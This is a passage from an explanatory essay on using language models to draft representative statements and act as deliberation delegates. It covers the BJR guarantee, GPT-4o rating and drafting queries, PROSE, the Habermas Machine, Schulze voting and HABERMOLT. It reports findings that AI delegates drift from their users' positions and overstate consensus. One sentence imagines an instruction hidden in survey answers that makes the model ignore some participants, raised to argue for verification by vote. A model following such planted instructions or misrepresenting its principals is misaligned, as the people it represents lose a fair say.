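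Process 1 is also quick. For 1,000 residents and five statements, it needs five generative queries and 3,000 predictions (1,000 in the first round, then 800, 600, 400 and 200).

### What one wrong prediction can do

Suppose the model misreads participant 4's interview and predicts a rating of 6 for A, when the true rating is 1. Its other 17 predictions are correct. The third-highest predicted rating for A is still 5, so the process picks A first, as before. But participants 1 and 4 now seem to like A most, so the process removes them together with either 2 or 3, who tie at 5. Say it removes 2. Among participants 3, 5 and 6, the lowest ratings are 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The process therefore picks C and returns A and C.

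Participants 4 to 6 now have a valid complaint. They rate B at 5, 4 and 4, and none of them rates either statement on the slate above 3, so matching them differently would not help. One wrong prediction has broken the guarantee and harmed all three participants, even though the model predicted the ratings of two of them perfectly.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements gives a group a valid complaint. This check would have caught the error if participant 5 had written B, but would have missed it if nobody had written anything similar. The residents would also have to do the rating themselves, because their delegates would probably repeat the misreading.

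### When a query cannot cover everyone

To answer a generative query, the model needs information about everyone in the group, which can easily take hundreds of tokens per person. GPT-4o, the model that Fish and colleagues used, could process 128,000 tokens at once, enough for about 256 people at 500 tokens each. Newer models can take longer prompts, but not long enough to describe every citizen of a large country. The question is then what an algorithm can guarantee if each generative query covers at most t participants.

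If t is even slightly smaller than n/k, no algorithm can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. The exact limit in the proof is

t = (n/k)(1 − 1/k)

With 100 participants and five statements, n/k is 20 and t is 16. Suppose one popular statement pleases all 100 people, and every group of up to 16 people also has a niche statement that pleases only them. The 16 people in a query like their niche statement as much as the popular one, so the model may return niche statements every time. Five niche statements please at most 80 people. The other 20 are a large enough group to deserve a statement, and they would all have liked the popular one. Fish and colleagues call this effect overshadowing.

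Queries that cover 20 people are enough in principle, because the algorithm can try every group of 20 and keep the best statement. But 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups, too many to try.

Making the queries larger does not solve the problem. Even if each query covers an eighth of the population, any algorithm that guarantees BJR needs, in the worst case, at least

(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

generative queries. For ten statements, that is about 832 queries with 1,000 people, which is feasible, but about 3 × 10³⁵ with 10,000 people.

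The proof is another case of overshadowing. Suppose 1,000 people are split at random into five camps of about 200, each with a statement that pleases everyone in the camp and nobody else. Every group of 50 people also has its own niche statements. A query that covers 125 people will include about 25 from each camp, so a niche statement that pleases 50 of the 125 beats every camp's statement. A camp's statement can win only if the query includes about twice as many of its members as expected, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the population grows. If an algorithm makes too few queries, there is some division into camps for which it finds only niche statements. Ten of those please at most 500 people. At least 500 others are spread over the five camps, so at least one camp has 100 or more members who like none of the ten statements, and a group of that size deserves one.

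### How sampling restores the guarantee

Both proofs rely on a world in which almost any group of people has a statement that pleases them and nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. Suppose three residents want a building of three, six and nine storeys respectively on the car park, and each prefers heights closer to their ideal. No height can please both the first and third residents more than it pleases the second.

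Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. It is the largest number d of people whom statements can divide in every possible way, meaning that for each subset of the d people, there is a statement that everyone in the subset rates at or above some level and the others rate below it. If residents disagree only about height, d is 2. A proposal can please either of two people, both or neither, but with three people, no proposal can please those who want the lowest and highest heights without also pleasing the one in between. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as social, economic and religious views, and people prefer statements closer to their own position, d is 4.

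When d is finite, the algorithm can work from random samples. Process 2 differs from Process 1 in two ways. In each round, it draws a random sample of the population and runs the generative query only on the people in the sample who do not yet have a statement. It also removes slightly fewer than n/k people per round, which leaves a margin for sampling error. Fish and colleagues prove that it satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains

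constant × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

people. A limit on d ensures that a sample of this size is accurate for every statement and every rating level at once. A statement that is popular in the sample must then be about equally popular in the whole population. The algorithm still runs discriminative queries for everyone, but each of those covers only one person.

The formula does not include the size of the population, so a sample large enough for a million people is also large enough for a hundred million. But the required sample is huge. With five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)) is about 12,000. The proof multiplies this by 16 and by another, unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the sample would be about 194,000 people. The theorem is therefore no use to a town of 1,000, and a country would need to describe far more people than would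 fit in a GPT-4o prompt. Much smaller samples may well work in practice, because the proof is based on the worst pattern of opinion with a given d, but the theorem does not cover them.

### A word budget and imperfect answers

Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the method in a 2025 sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. In the original, someone chooses the number of statements in advance, and the statements can be any length. The sequel replaces that number with a budget of B words for the whole slate. According to their conference slides, the aim is for x% of users to control about x% of the words. With n users, a statement of c words therefore needs c × n/B supporters. If the town allows 200 words for 1,000 residents, a 20-word statement needs 100 supporters.

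In this version, the generative query requests the statement, within a given length, that the most people in S would rate at or above a given level. The algorithm starts at the highest level and tries one length after another. When a statement has at least the number of predicted supporters required for its length, the algorithm adds it and removes that number of its strongest supporters. When no length yields such a statement, the algorithm moves down one level. In the six-person example, a statement that uses half the budget needs three supporters. If every statement is that long, the algorithm finds none with enough support at level 6, then adds A at level 5 and B at level 4.

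Boehmer and colleagues allow for four kinds of error:

- β: a predicted rating can be up to β points too high or too low.
- γ: the generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have.
- δ: its supporters may rate it up to δ points below the level requested.
- μ: the model may find only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. GPT-4o often wrote less than it was allowed to.

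The slate then provably satisfies a weaker form of BJR. For a complaint to be valid, the group must be at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size, and each member must rate their own statement more than 2β + δ points below θ. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, the size factor is 1/0.72, or about 1.39. For a 20-word statement, the guarantee would then protect only groups of at least 139 residents, and only from a shortfall of more than 3 points.

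The error β counts twice because predictions can be too low or too high. If the predicted ratings for a statement people would like are too low, the algorithm may not add it until the level has dropped by β. If the prediction for how one of those people would rate a different statement is too high, the algorithm may then match that person to it even though their true rating is another β points lower. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ, and that the factor 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible when the slate has many statements.

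This guarantee is weak because β has to cover the model's largest error. The model's prediction for participant 4 was off by 5 points, so β is at least 5 and the permitted shortfall is at least 10 points on a scale that ends at 6. The guarantee is then worthless, even though the actual harm was modest. If participants 4 to 6 all take C, each has a statement rated 3, one point below the level that all three would give B. A small average error in a test doesn't show that β is small, because one large error among 3,000 predictions is enough to make β large.

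Boehmer and colleagues also simulated the effect of errors. They invented populations of 60 participants with opinions from 1 to 5 on five issues, so they could calculate the right answer to every query and then add errors of a known size. With exact answers, none of the 100 slates violated BJR. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, 45 slates violated it, even though a participant's ratings could range over as much as 20 points. A version of the algorithm that made fewer queries, requesting statements only at the current level and not at higher ones, produced 65 violations. When they raised β and δ to 2 and lowered γ and μ to 0.7, every slate from the full version violated BJR.

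The violations were much milder than the worst case in the theorem. The smaller errors broke exact BJR in nearly half the cases, but they lowered the average rating that participants gave their own statement only from 4.49, with exact answers, to 4.26. The larger errors lowered it to 3.44.

### One statement per person

BJR counts only each participant's rating of the statement matched to them, whereas older requirements for choosing a representative committee often add up what a voter gets from all its members. Suppose two statements are to be chosen for two residents. Each resident has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both residents rate each of two compromise statements 2. Adding up the ratings favours the two compromises, which give each resident a total of 4, against 3 from the two specific statements. BJR requires the two specific statements, because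 each resident can then be matched to a statement they rate 3 instead of 2.

Fish and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each statement should express a whole viewpoint. They say that adding up ratings would lead to vague, inoffensive slates that reveal little about what people think. Their choice makes sense for a council that wants to understand its residents, but it works less well for a question with separate parts, where a resident might agree with one statement about parking and another about rents.

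Boehmer and colleagues partly address this. Two statements can be joined into one that is as long as both together. If each person's rating of the joined statement is the sum of their ratings of the two, any slate that satisfies the exact version of BJR also satisfies a well-known requirement that, unlike BJR, counts several statements per person. That assumption is plausible for a statement about parking and another about rents, but not for two statements that repeat or contradict each other.

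### What BJR does not promise

A slate can satisfy BJR even if only one member of a group is content. Suppose six residents get four statements, so any three residents should get two. Three residents like the same two statements, but the slate contains neither. Instead, it has one statement that only two of them like and one for each of the other three residents. The third member of the group gets nothing they like, but one person is too few for a valid complaint under BJR, so the slate passes.

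*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a requirement that this slate would fail, because the requirement lets larger groups claim several places. The system it describes picks a few simulated people for each question, perhaps ten out of a thousand, and uses their answers as the slate. It avoids the generative query because that takes too many language-model calls for a chatbot that has to reply quickly. As a result, the slate cannot include a compromise that none of the simulated people would have written.

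BJR also depends on a shared rating level. Everyone in a large group may prefer the same alternative to their own statement and still have no valid complaint, if one member rates their own statement as highly as another member rates the alternative. This is more likely when people use the rating scale differently.

A stronger rule would forbid any case in which n/k people all prefer the same alternative, but sometimes no slate can satisfy it. Fish and colleagues show this with a cycle like the one among the three voters at the start. Three residents rate statements α, β and γ as follows:

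| Resident | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Three more residents have the same pattern of ratings for three other statements, and the slate has room for only three statements, so at least one trio gets at most one of its own. If the first trio gets only α, residents 2 and 3 would both prefer β, and two of the six residents are enough to deserve one of the three statements. The same problem arises whichever statements the slate contains. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, obtain a related guarantee by drawing a single statement at random, but it applies only to people's prospects before the draw.

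BJR guarantees nothing to groups smaller than n/k. With five statements for 1,000 residents, 199 people who agree about everything could end up without one. A slate also doesn't settle what the town should do, since one statement can call for flats and another can oppose them. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for one statement of common ground instead. Their generative query is much easier to carry out, because the model only has to supply a random statement, not the best one for a group.

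## Running the drafting algorithm with a language model

The guarantee of balanced justified representation (BJR) assumes that both queries return perfect answers, which no language model is certain to give. Fish and colleagues built the queries from prompts to GPT-4o and tested them on a survey in which 100 Americans described their views on abortion. They then used the algorithm to draft five statements and asked 100 other people how well the statements captured their own views.

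### Predicting a rating

Each participant answered four open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained every rating.

To predict how someone would rate a new statement, GPT-4o receives the survey as if that person were still filling it in. The prompt contains their written answers, their ratings of other statements with the explanations, and finally the new statement. The past ratings show how this person uses the scale, since people with the same opinion of a statement may rate it differently.

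The model answers with a single digit, but it also gives a probability for every digit it might have chosen. The query uses these to calculate an expected rating:

DISC(i, α) = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + ... + 6·P(6)

If the model gives a 20% chance to a rating of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the prediction is the weighted average, 4.1. Whole-number predictions would produce many ties, making it harder for an algorithm to pick the 20 people who like a statement most.

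Fish and colleagues tested this by hiding one rating at a time and predicting it from everything else. The 500 predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. Since the algorithm depends only on the order of the ratings, they also checked whether the model ordered pairs of ratings correctly. It did so for 86.7% of the pairs whose true ratings differed, and for 83.3% of those in which two people rated the same statement. The algorithm makes this second kind of comparison when it decides whom a statement should represent.

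An average error of 0.93 on this scale equals 0.845 on the accuracy score that Peng and colleagues used, and their digital twins scored 0.748. Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the evidence matched the question. Two of the five example statements supported legal abortion, and people's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.88. When Fish and colleagues hid one of them, the prompt usually still contained a rating of a very similar statement. Copying the rating of the most similar statement might also have worked well, but the only baseline they mention is a predictor that always gives the same answer, which scores 50% on pairs.

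*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) is more pessimistic, and concludes that language models are weak at predicting preferences over new statements, especially on contested topics. Abortion is contested but also familiar, and knowing which side someone is on is enough to predict most of their ratings. A council asking about a car park could not predict ratings this way.

### Drafting for a group

For the generative query, Fish and colleagues first tried a single prompt that described all the participants and asked for the best statement for r of them. According to the earlier version of their paper, the result changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the participants. It also depended too little on r, although a statement for a few people should be very different from one for many. With large groups, the model wrote bland statements, probably because it was generating text that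 would suit everyone.

The query really involves two tasks, which are finding r people who could agree and writing something they would agree on. GPT-4o was poor at the first and good at the second, so the team gave the first task to a clustering method:

1. GPT-4o summarises each participant's answers as short points. The summaries leave out the ratings, so that the drafts don't simply imitate the example statements.
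2. The program picks 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each one fits each participant. Every participant then has a list of 50 numbers, and people with similar lists probably have similar views.
3. The program divides the participants who still need a statement into groups of 20. It also forms two groups of five and two of ten, each made up of a random participant and the people most like them.
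4. For each group, GPT-4o lists the common themes and the disagreements. It then writes a statement in the voice of one imaginary person, aiming to satisfy the least satisfied member.
5. The rating query predicts how everyone still waiting would rate each draft. The program keeps the draft whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best, and unused drafts from earlier rounds can compete again.

With 100 participants and five statements, this takes 35 drafts and at least 2,300 predictions, compared with 300 if the generative query were perfect. In 2023, the team spent about $500 on 8,000 predictions. At that price, the 23,000 predictions for a town of 1,000 people would have cost about $1,400, and models have become much cheaper since.

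To test GPT-4o's drafts, the team drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared the drafts with the statements the four had written themselves. Each statement was judged by how well it satisfied the group's least satisfied member. By that measure, a single draft beat all four human statements 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the best of four drafts beat them 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was a fairly easy test for GPT-4o, because the participants had been describing their own positions and had not been asked to write a compromise.

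A second test showed why several drafts are better than one. For each of 50 random sets of 80 participants, the team looked for a statement that 20 of the 80 would rate highly. A single draft was close to the maximum about half the time but sometimes poor. The best of four drafts, each written for a different group, was nearly always close to the maximum.

Participants had finished the survey before GPT-4o wrote any of these drafts, so none of them scored the drafts. The rating query supplied all the scores, and the same scores were used both to choose the best draft and to evaluate it. This makes the results look better than they are. Suppose two drafts both deserve a 4, and the query predicts 3.6 for one and 4.5 for the other. The program picks the second and records a score of 4.5, although that draft is no better than the first.

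Blair and Larson build fairness into the choice of each word, so they don't need to repeatedly draft and score statements. But their method produces a single consensus statement, and a slate needs several statements that may disagree.

### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues ran both surveys on 8 and 9 August 2024. They recruited 110 people for each and removed answers that showed little effort or seemed to come from a chatbot, including one that contained the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o". From the remaining respondents, they chose 100 people who matched the United States on gender and on voting in 2020, although the first sample was younger than the country as a whole.

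The algorithm produced three statements that firmly supported legal abortion and one that opposed it in most cases. The fifth opposed abortion as a form of birth control but supported keeping it legal when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. The slate is roughly proportional to the participants' views. In the first survey, about 60 of the 100 participants liked one of the two examples supporting legal abortion best. About eight others preferred an example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards. No statement on the slate takes that position, but each statement represents 20 participants, so eight are too few to warrant one.

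For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o all the survey answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements. The 100 new people rated all ten statements in random order. For each slate, the team matched 20 people to each statement to get the highest average rating.

| Result for 100 new people | Algorithm | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of own statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
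| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

So 84 people felt that the algorithm's slate represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the single prompt.

The last row comes from a partial check for BJR violations. For each slate, the team took the five statements on the other slate as rivals and looked for the largest group that met all of BJR's conditions for a complaint except size. A group of 20 would have been a violation. For the algorithm's slate, the largest group was five people, all of whom would have preferred a total ban on abortion. For the other slate, it was nine people who preferred one of the algorithm's statements in favour of legal abortion. Neither slate failed the check, but BJR covers every possible statement and the check covered only five for each slate.

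An earlier pilot, in November 2023, was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. It used an older model, GPT-4, and a five-point scale. Of 100 new people, 93 said that their statement captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". This isn't necessarily more impressive than the abortion result, because four of the five statements made similar points about privacy and users' control over their data, and most people seem to have agreed with them. The pilot also had no rival slate for comparison, so it can't show what the algorithm contributed.

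### How much the algorithm added

GPT-4o seems to account for most of the high ratings in the abortion pilot, since the slate from a single prompt was rated within 0.16 points of the algorithm's. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because the team tested one slate from each method and GPT-4o's output varies between runs.

The single prompt was not a very strong baseline either. It asked GPT-4o for five different beliefs, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree, but did not ask it to give common views more space. GPT-4o returned five distinct positions. A prompt that asked for a proportional slate might have closed some of the gap.

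The matching raised both scores because it took place after people had rated the statements. The average of all the ratings was 2.74, far below 5.31. Much of that increase is legitimate, because a slate is supposed to contain one good statement for each person, and an opponent of abortion will dislike three of the five. But people's ratings also vary at random, and matching afterwards selects the ratings that happened to be high.

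Suppose someone's real opinion of three nearly identical statements is 5, but each rating comes out as 4 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 6 a quarter of the time. If the matching can always pick this person's highest rating, the expected score is

(37/64) × 6 + (26/64) × 5 + (1/64) × 4 ≈ 5.56

With two such statements, it would be about 5.38. The algorithm's slate had three very similar statements in favour of legal abortion, while the single prompt's slate had two that were fairly close. These error rates are invented, but they show that some of a 0.16-point gap could come from the matching alone. If people rated the statements twice, the team could do the matching with the first set of ratings and report the second, which would remove the problem.

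The evidence on proportionality favours the algorithm a little more clearly, since its largest complaining group was smaller. A single prompt also did badly in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which asked GPT-4.1 mini to pick a representative set from a list of people's opinions. The model did worse than most other methods for most sizes of set, but it sometimes returned too few opinions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

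The comparison is worth repeating with a current model, since GPT-4o is now old. Clustering helped with GPT-4o's difficulty in finding people who could agree. If newer models have overcome that difficulty, the single prompt could improve the most. The algorithm would still have the practical advantage of recording whom each statement is meant to represent, so a council could ask those residents whether it represents them.

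### PROSE and its four datasets

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia implemented their version of the algorithm, which has a word budget and allows for errors, as a program called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). PROSE can use any text from each person, so it doesn't need a special survey. Given a total length, it sets the number of statements and the length of each.

Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to favour short, generic statements, so PROSE predicts two scores from 1 to 6. One is how far the person agrees with the statement, and the other is how much of the detail in their own text it contains. The final score is

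agreement − (6 − specificity)/5

A vague statement with an agreement score of 6 and a specificity score of 1 gets 5.0. A detailed statement with an agreement score of 5.5 and a specificity score of 5 gets 5.3, so it ranks higher.

The tests of PROSE used four datasets. Three each contained reviews from 80 patients, two of them about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. One of the birth control sets had equal numbers of every star rating, while the other had only extreme and middling ratings. The fourth dataset contained suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, taken from a real discussion on Polis. PROSE was allowed 160 words for each set of reviews (two per patient) and 164 for Bowling Green (four per resident).

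PROSE was compared with four other methods. Two were prompts that asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate, one giving it only the topic and the other adding everyone's text. The third grouped similar people by clustering and wrote one statement for each group. The fourth was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length, as in the original algorithm.

| Method | Birth control (all ratings) | Birth control (extreme and middling) | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
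|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Five statements, any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One prompt with the topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

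The first number is the average score, from 1 to 6, that people's own statements received. A 3 means the statement captures most of the person's opinion and reasoning, with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 means it captures about two thirds of the details. PROSE had the highest average on every dataset, and 14 of its 16 leads were statistically significant at the 5% level. Both exceptions were on the weight-loss reviews, where the prompt that included no reviews scored higher than the one that included all of them.

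The comparison is fairer than the abortion pilot in that PROSE had to keep the matches it made while drafting, whereas the two single-prompt methods got the best possible matches after scoring. Boehmer and colleagues estimate that rematching PROSE in the same way would usually raise its average by about 15%, or roughly half a point, which gives some idea of how much matching afterwards can raise a slate's average.

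The percentages in brackets come from a test of proportionality. The team took 100 drafts that PROSE had written along the way and counted how many would give some group a valid complaint against the finished slate. PROSE did best here too, but the test probably favours it, because PROSE had already evaluated these drafts and the other methods had not. More importantly, even PROSE's slates had violations on every dataset. A single violation fails the exact requirement, so the guarantee did not hold with a real language model, at least by this measure. The standard is demanding, however, because a ten-word statement about the birth control pill needs only five supporters among the 80 patients, so a few wrong scores can create a violation or hide one.

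The main weakness of the experiment is that those scores came from GPT-4o, not from the patients or residents. Boehmer and colleagues used a longer scoring prompt than the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be evaluated with its own prompt. They checked both prompts against the votes of 51 people on Polis. For 84% of them, each prompt gave a higher average score to five statements the person had voted for than to five they had voted against. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and averaging five statements on each side makes the task much easier than scoring one.

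They also compared how strongly the two prompts separated each person's liked and disliked statements, and found a correlation of only 0.13. They conclude that the prompts are fairly independent. The low correlation may also mean that the size of a score is mostly noise, since two good measures of the same preference should agree more.

Kraiczy and colleagues' method for picking a few simulated people per question met their standard of proportionality more often than ordinary clustering or random choice did, on political questions and on requests for personal advice from Reddit. But their tests have the same difficulty, because the population the method had to represent was also simulated.

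PROSE's slates can also be awkward to read. One slate about birth control had 14 statements, including two nearly identical ones about side effects settling down and one that was just the word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that a long statement often narrowly misses the support it needs at a high rating level. Some of its supporters then go to a short statement, leaving too few for the long one when the level drops. A council would probably want an editor to merge the duplicates, but any rewritten statement would need a new check with the people it represents.

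### Voting before the slate is adopted

The guarantee cannot be relied on in practice, so a high-stakes decision needs the "trust, but verify" check, in which participants rate both the slate and each other's statements. If the slate fails, Fish and colleagues suggest that the organisers rerun the process or choose, from the statements participants have rated, a slate that satisfies BJR among them.

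With the second option, the result is no worse than that of an ordinary process without a language model, no matter what goes wrong in the drafting, including deliberate manipulation. For example, if someone hid an instruction in their survey answers that made the model ignore supporters of parking, those supporters could still defeat the slate, provided that one of them had written a statement the rest liked.

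Neither pilot tried this. The new participants rated only statements that a language model had written, so the slate was not tested against statements written by people.

In a town of 1,000 people, the full version would be too much work, because every resident would write a statement and rate everyone else's, which comes to about a million ratings. A smaller version could draw 50 of the residents' statements at random as rivals to the slate, and ask each resident to rate 20 of them along with the five on the slate. Each rival would then get about 400 ratings. A valid complaint against a slate of five needs 200 residents, so about 80 of the 400 raters should share it. If a rival came close to that number, the council could show it to the other 600 residents.

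Polis and the similar platform Remesh already work with incomplete ratings like these. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) calls handling them the key technical challenge for such platforms.

A random draw of 50 statements would almost certainly include one from any given group of 200 residents, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.8⁵⁰, or 1 in 70,000. But one member's wording may not suit the other 199, and the group can complain only about a statement that all its members rate highly. The council could reduce this risk by adding the algorithm's unused drafts to the vote, because GPT-4o wrote them to suit whole groups.

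## Having delegates write and rank one common text

A council that has to act usually needs one text rather than several. The Habermas Machine drafts one for people who take part themselves, while simulated delegates write and vote on HABERMOLT.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about a quarter of an hour:

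1. Everyone privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank them, and the program picks a winner from these predictions. It repeats the process to get several statements.
3. The participants rank those statements themselves.
4. Everyone privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafts new statements using the opinions and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
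6. They choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The smaller model in step 2 is already a simple delegate, because it votes on each person's behalf in a simulated election. But its votes only produce a shortlist, which the people themselves rank. Jarrett and colleagues delegated one more step, writing the critiques.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups to write a rival statement. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the team controlled for length.

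The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time, but they might have liked it more because they had put more work into it. To test this, the team had 245 new people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. These people preferred the statements from the version that had received them.

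People's views also moved closer together. The team measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change. A resident who sends a delegate misses whatever caused this movement, so her own view may stay the same even if her delegate helps to write an excellent compromise.

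A common text can easily reflect mainly the majority's views. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each person's opinion contributed to the position a statement took. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. Outside raters, however, saw no difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view.

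The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, although it did not include the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. The machine does not check facts, so the statement it writes for a badly informed group can be wrong or incomplete.

### The Schulze method

Both systems choose the winning statement with a voting rule that Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. Suppose 15 residents rank three statements about the car park. Statement A calls for flats, B for keeping the parking, and C for a study of the options.

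| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Ten residents prefer A to B, 11 prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so comparing the statements in pairs doesn't produce a winner.

The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a chain of wins from A to C. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority, and the strength of X against Y is that of the strongest chain between them:

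P(X, Y) = max over chains from X to Y of (the smallest majority in the chain)

The chain from A through B to C has majorities of 10 and 11, so P(A, C) = 10. C beats A directly with nine votes, and no other chain from C to A is stronger, so P(C, A) = 9 and A finishes ahead of C. P(A, B) = 10, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 9, so A also finishes ahead of B and wins. When three statements form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities.

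Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that could handle near-identical statements, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose someone adds A2, a rewording of A, and three of A's six supporters now put it first. If the council counted only first choices, B would win with five votes, against four for C and three each for A and A2. Under the Schulze method, both versions of A still beat B by 10 to 5 and the indirect wins are the same as before, so one of them wins. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) proves that this holds in general. He also lists more than 200 organisations that use the method, as well as the Spanish town of Silla, which adopted it for referendums.

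The method does not protect against near-identical voters, so anyone who can enter three agents gets three rankings. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their July 2026 essay on what they learned from building HABERMOLT, Low and Duys accept that people could game the method this way, or by pushing an agent towards a more extreme position than their own.

### How HABERMOLT works

HABERMOLT is a public website. By late May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions, or about 17 per deliberation. An agent's work goes as follows:

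1. It interviews its user in a casual chat, asking one question at a time.
2. It saves what seems worth keeping in a memory, a single text document that it uses in every deliberation.
3. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic first.
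4. It writes the user's opinion in two to four sentences. Its prompt tells it to begin with a clear position, to avoid words such as "however", and to admit it if the memory gives no clear signal.
5. It reads everyone's opinions and can propose a common statement if it judges that an important position is missing.
6. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner from all the agents' rankings.
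7. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the proposed statement at any time, and the platform recalculates the result.

There are no rounds and no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving after agents have submitted their rankings. The platform puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next run. *Habermolt* calls this an unbiased starting position, but it can make a statement the winner before any agent has evaluated it. Suppose a fourth statement joins the 15 residents' rankings and the platform puts it second, just above the old middle choice. It then beats A by 9 to 6, B by 10 to 5 and C by 11 to 4. If it were placed just below the old middle choice, it would lose to all three. A council using such a system should leave new statements out of the count until the agents have ranked them.

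### Opinions written without the person

To see whether agents brought their users' individual views into a deliberation, the HABERMOLT team measured how similar the opinions were. A program turned each opinion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical texts would score 1.

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
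|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| From outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents with longer memories were, if anything, slightly more like the rest (a correlation of 0.15). Agents from outside the platform could use other models, but their opinions were just as similar, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. When an agent's memory contains little about a topic, the agent seems to write what a language model would write without that memory.

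The advantage of topic interviews is based on only 33 opinions. People who complete an interview on a topic may also hold more distinctive views about it. People who agree should have similar opinions, so similarity is not necessarily an error. The team did not compare the agents' opinions with ones the users had written themselves, which would have been a better test. Still, the result fits Su and colleagues' finding that general interviews seldom covered the situation a later question described.

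If delegates share a model's habits, their agreement is weak evidence that their principals agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with records of 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao created an agent for each person that started from that person's answer before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in unanimous agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups and 96% when the same model reasoned at length before answering.

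Many of the agents had abandoned the answers they were meant to start from. The final answer matched the person's original one 35% of the time, and only 17% with longer reasoning. When Shao reworded the puzzle to make it less familiar, the reasoning agents agreed in almost every group, and in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, they agreed in 91% of groups even when they could not see each other's messages, so discussion can't explain most of their agreement. A puzzle with a correct answer is very different from a question about a car park, though, and Shao reports that agents converged too little on a more subjective task.

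### A representative statement that commits nobody

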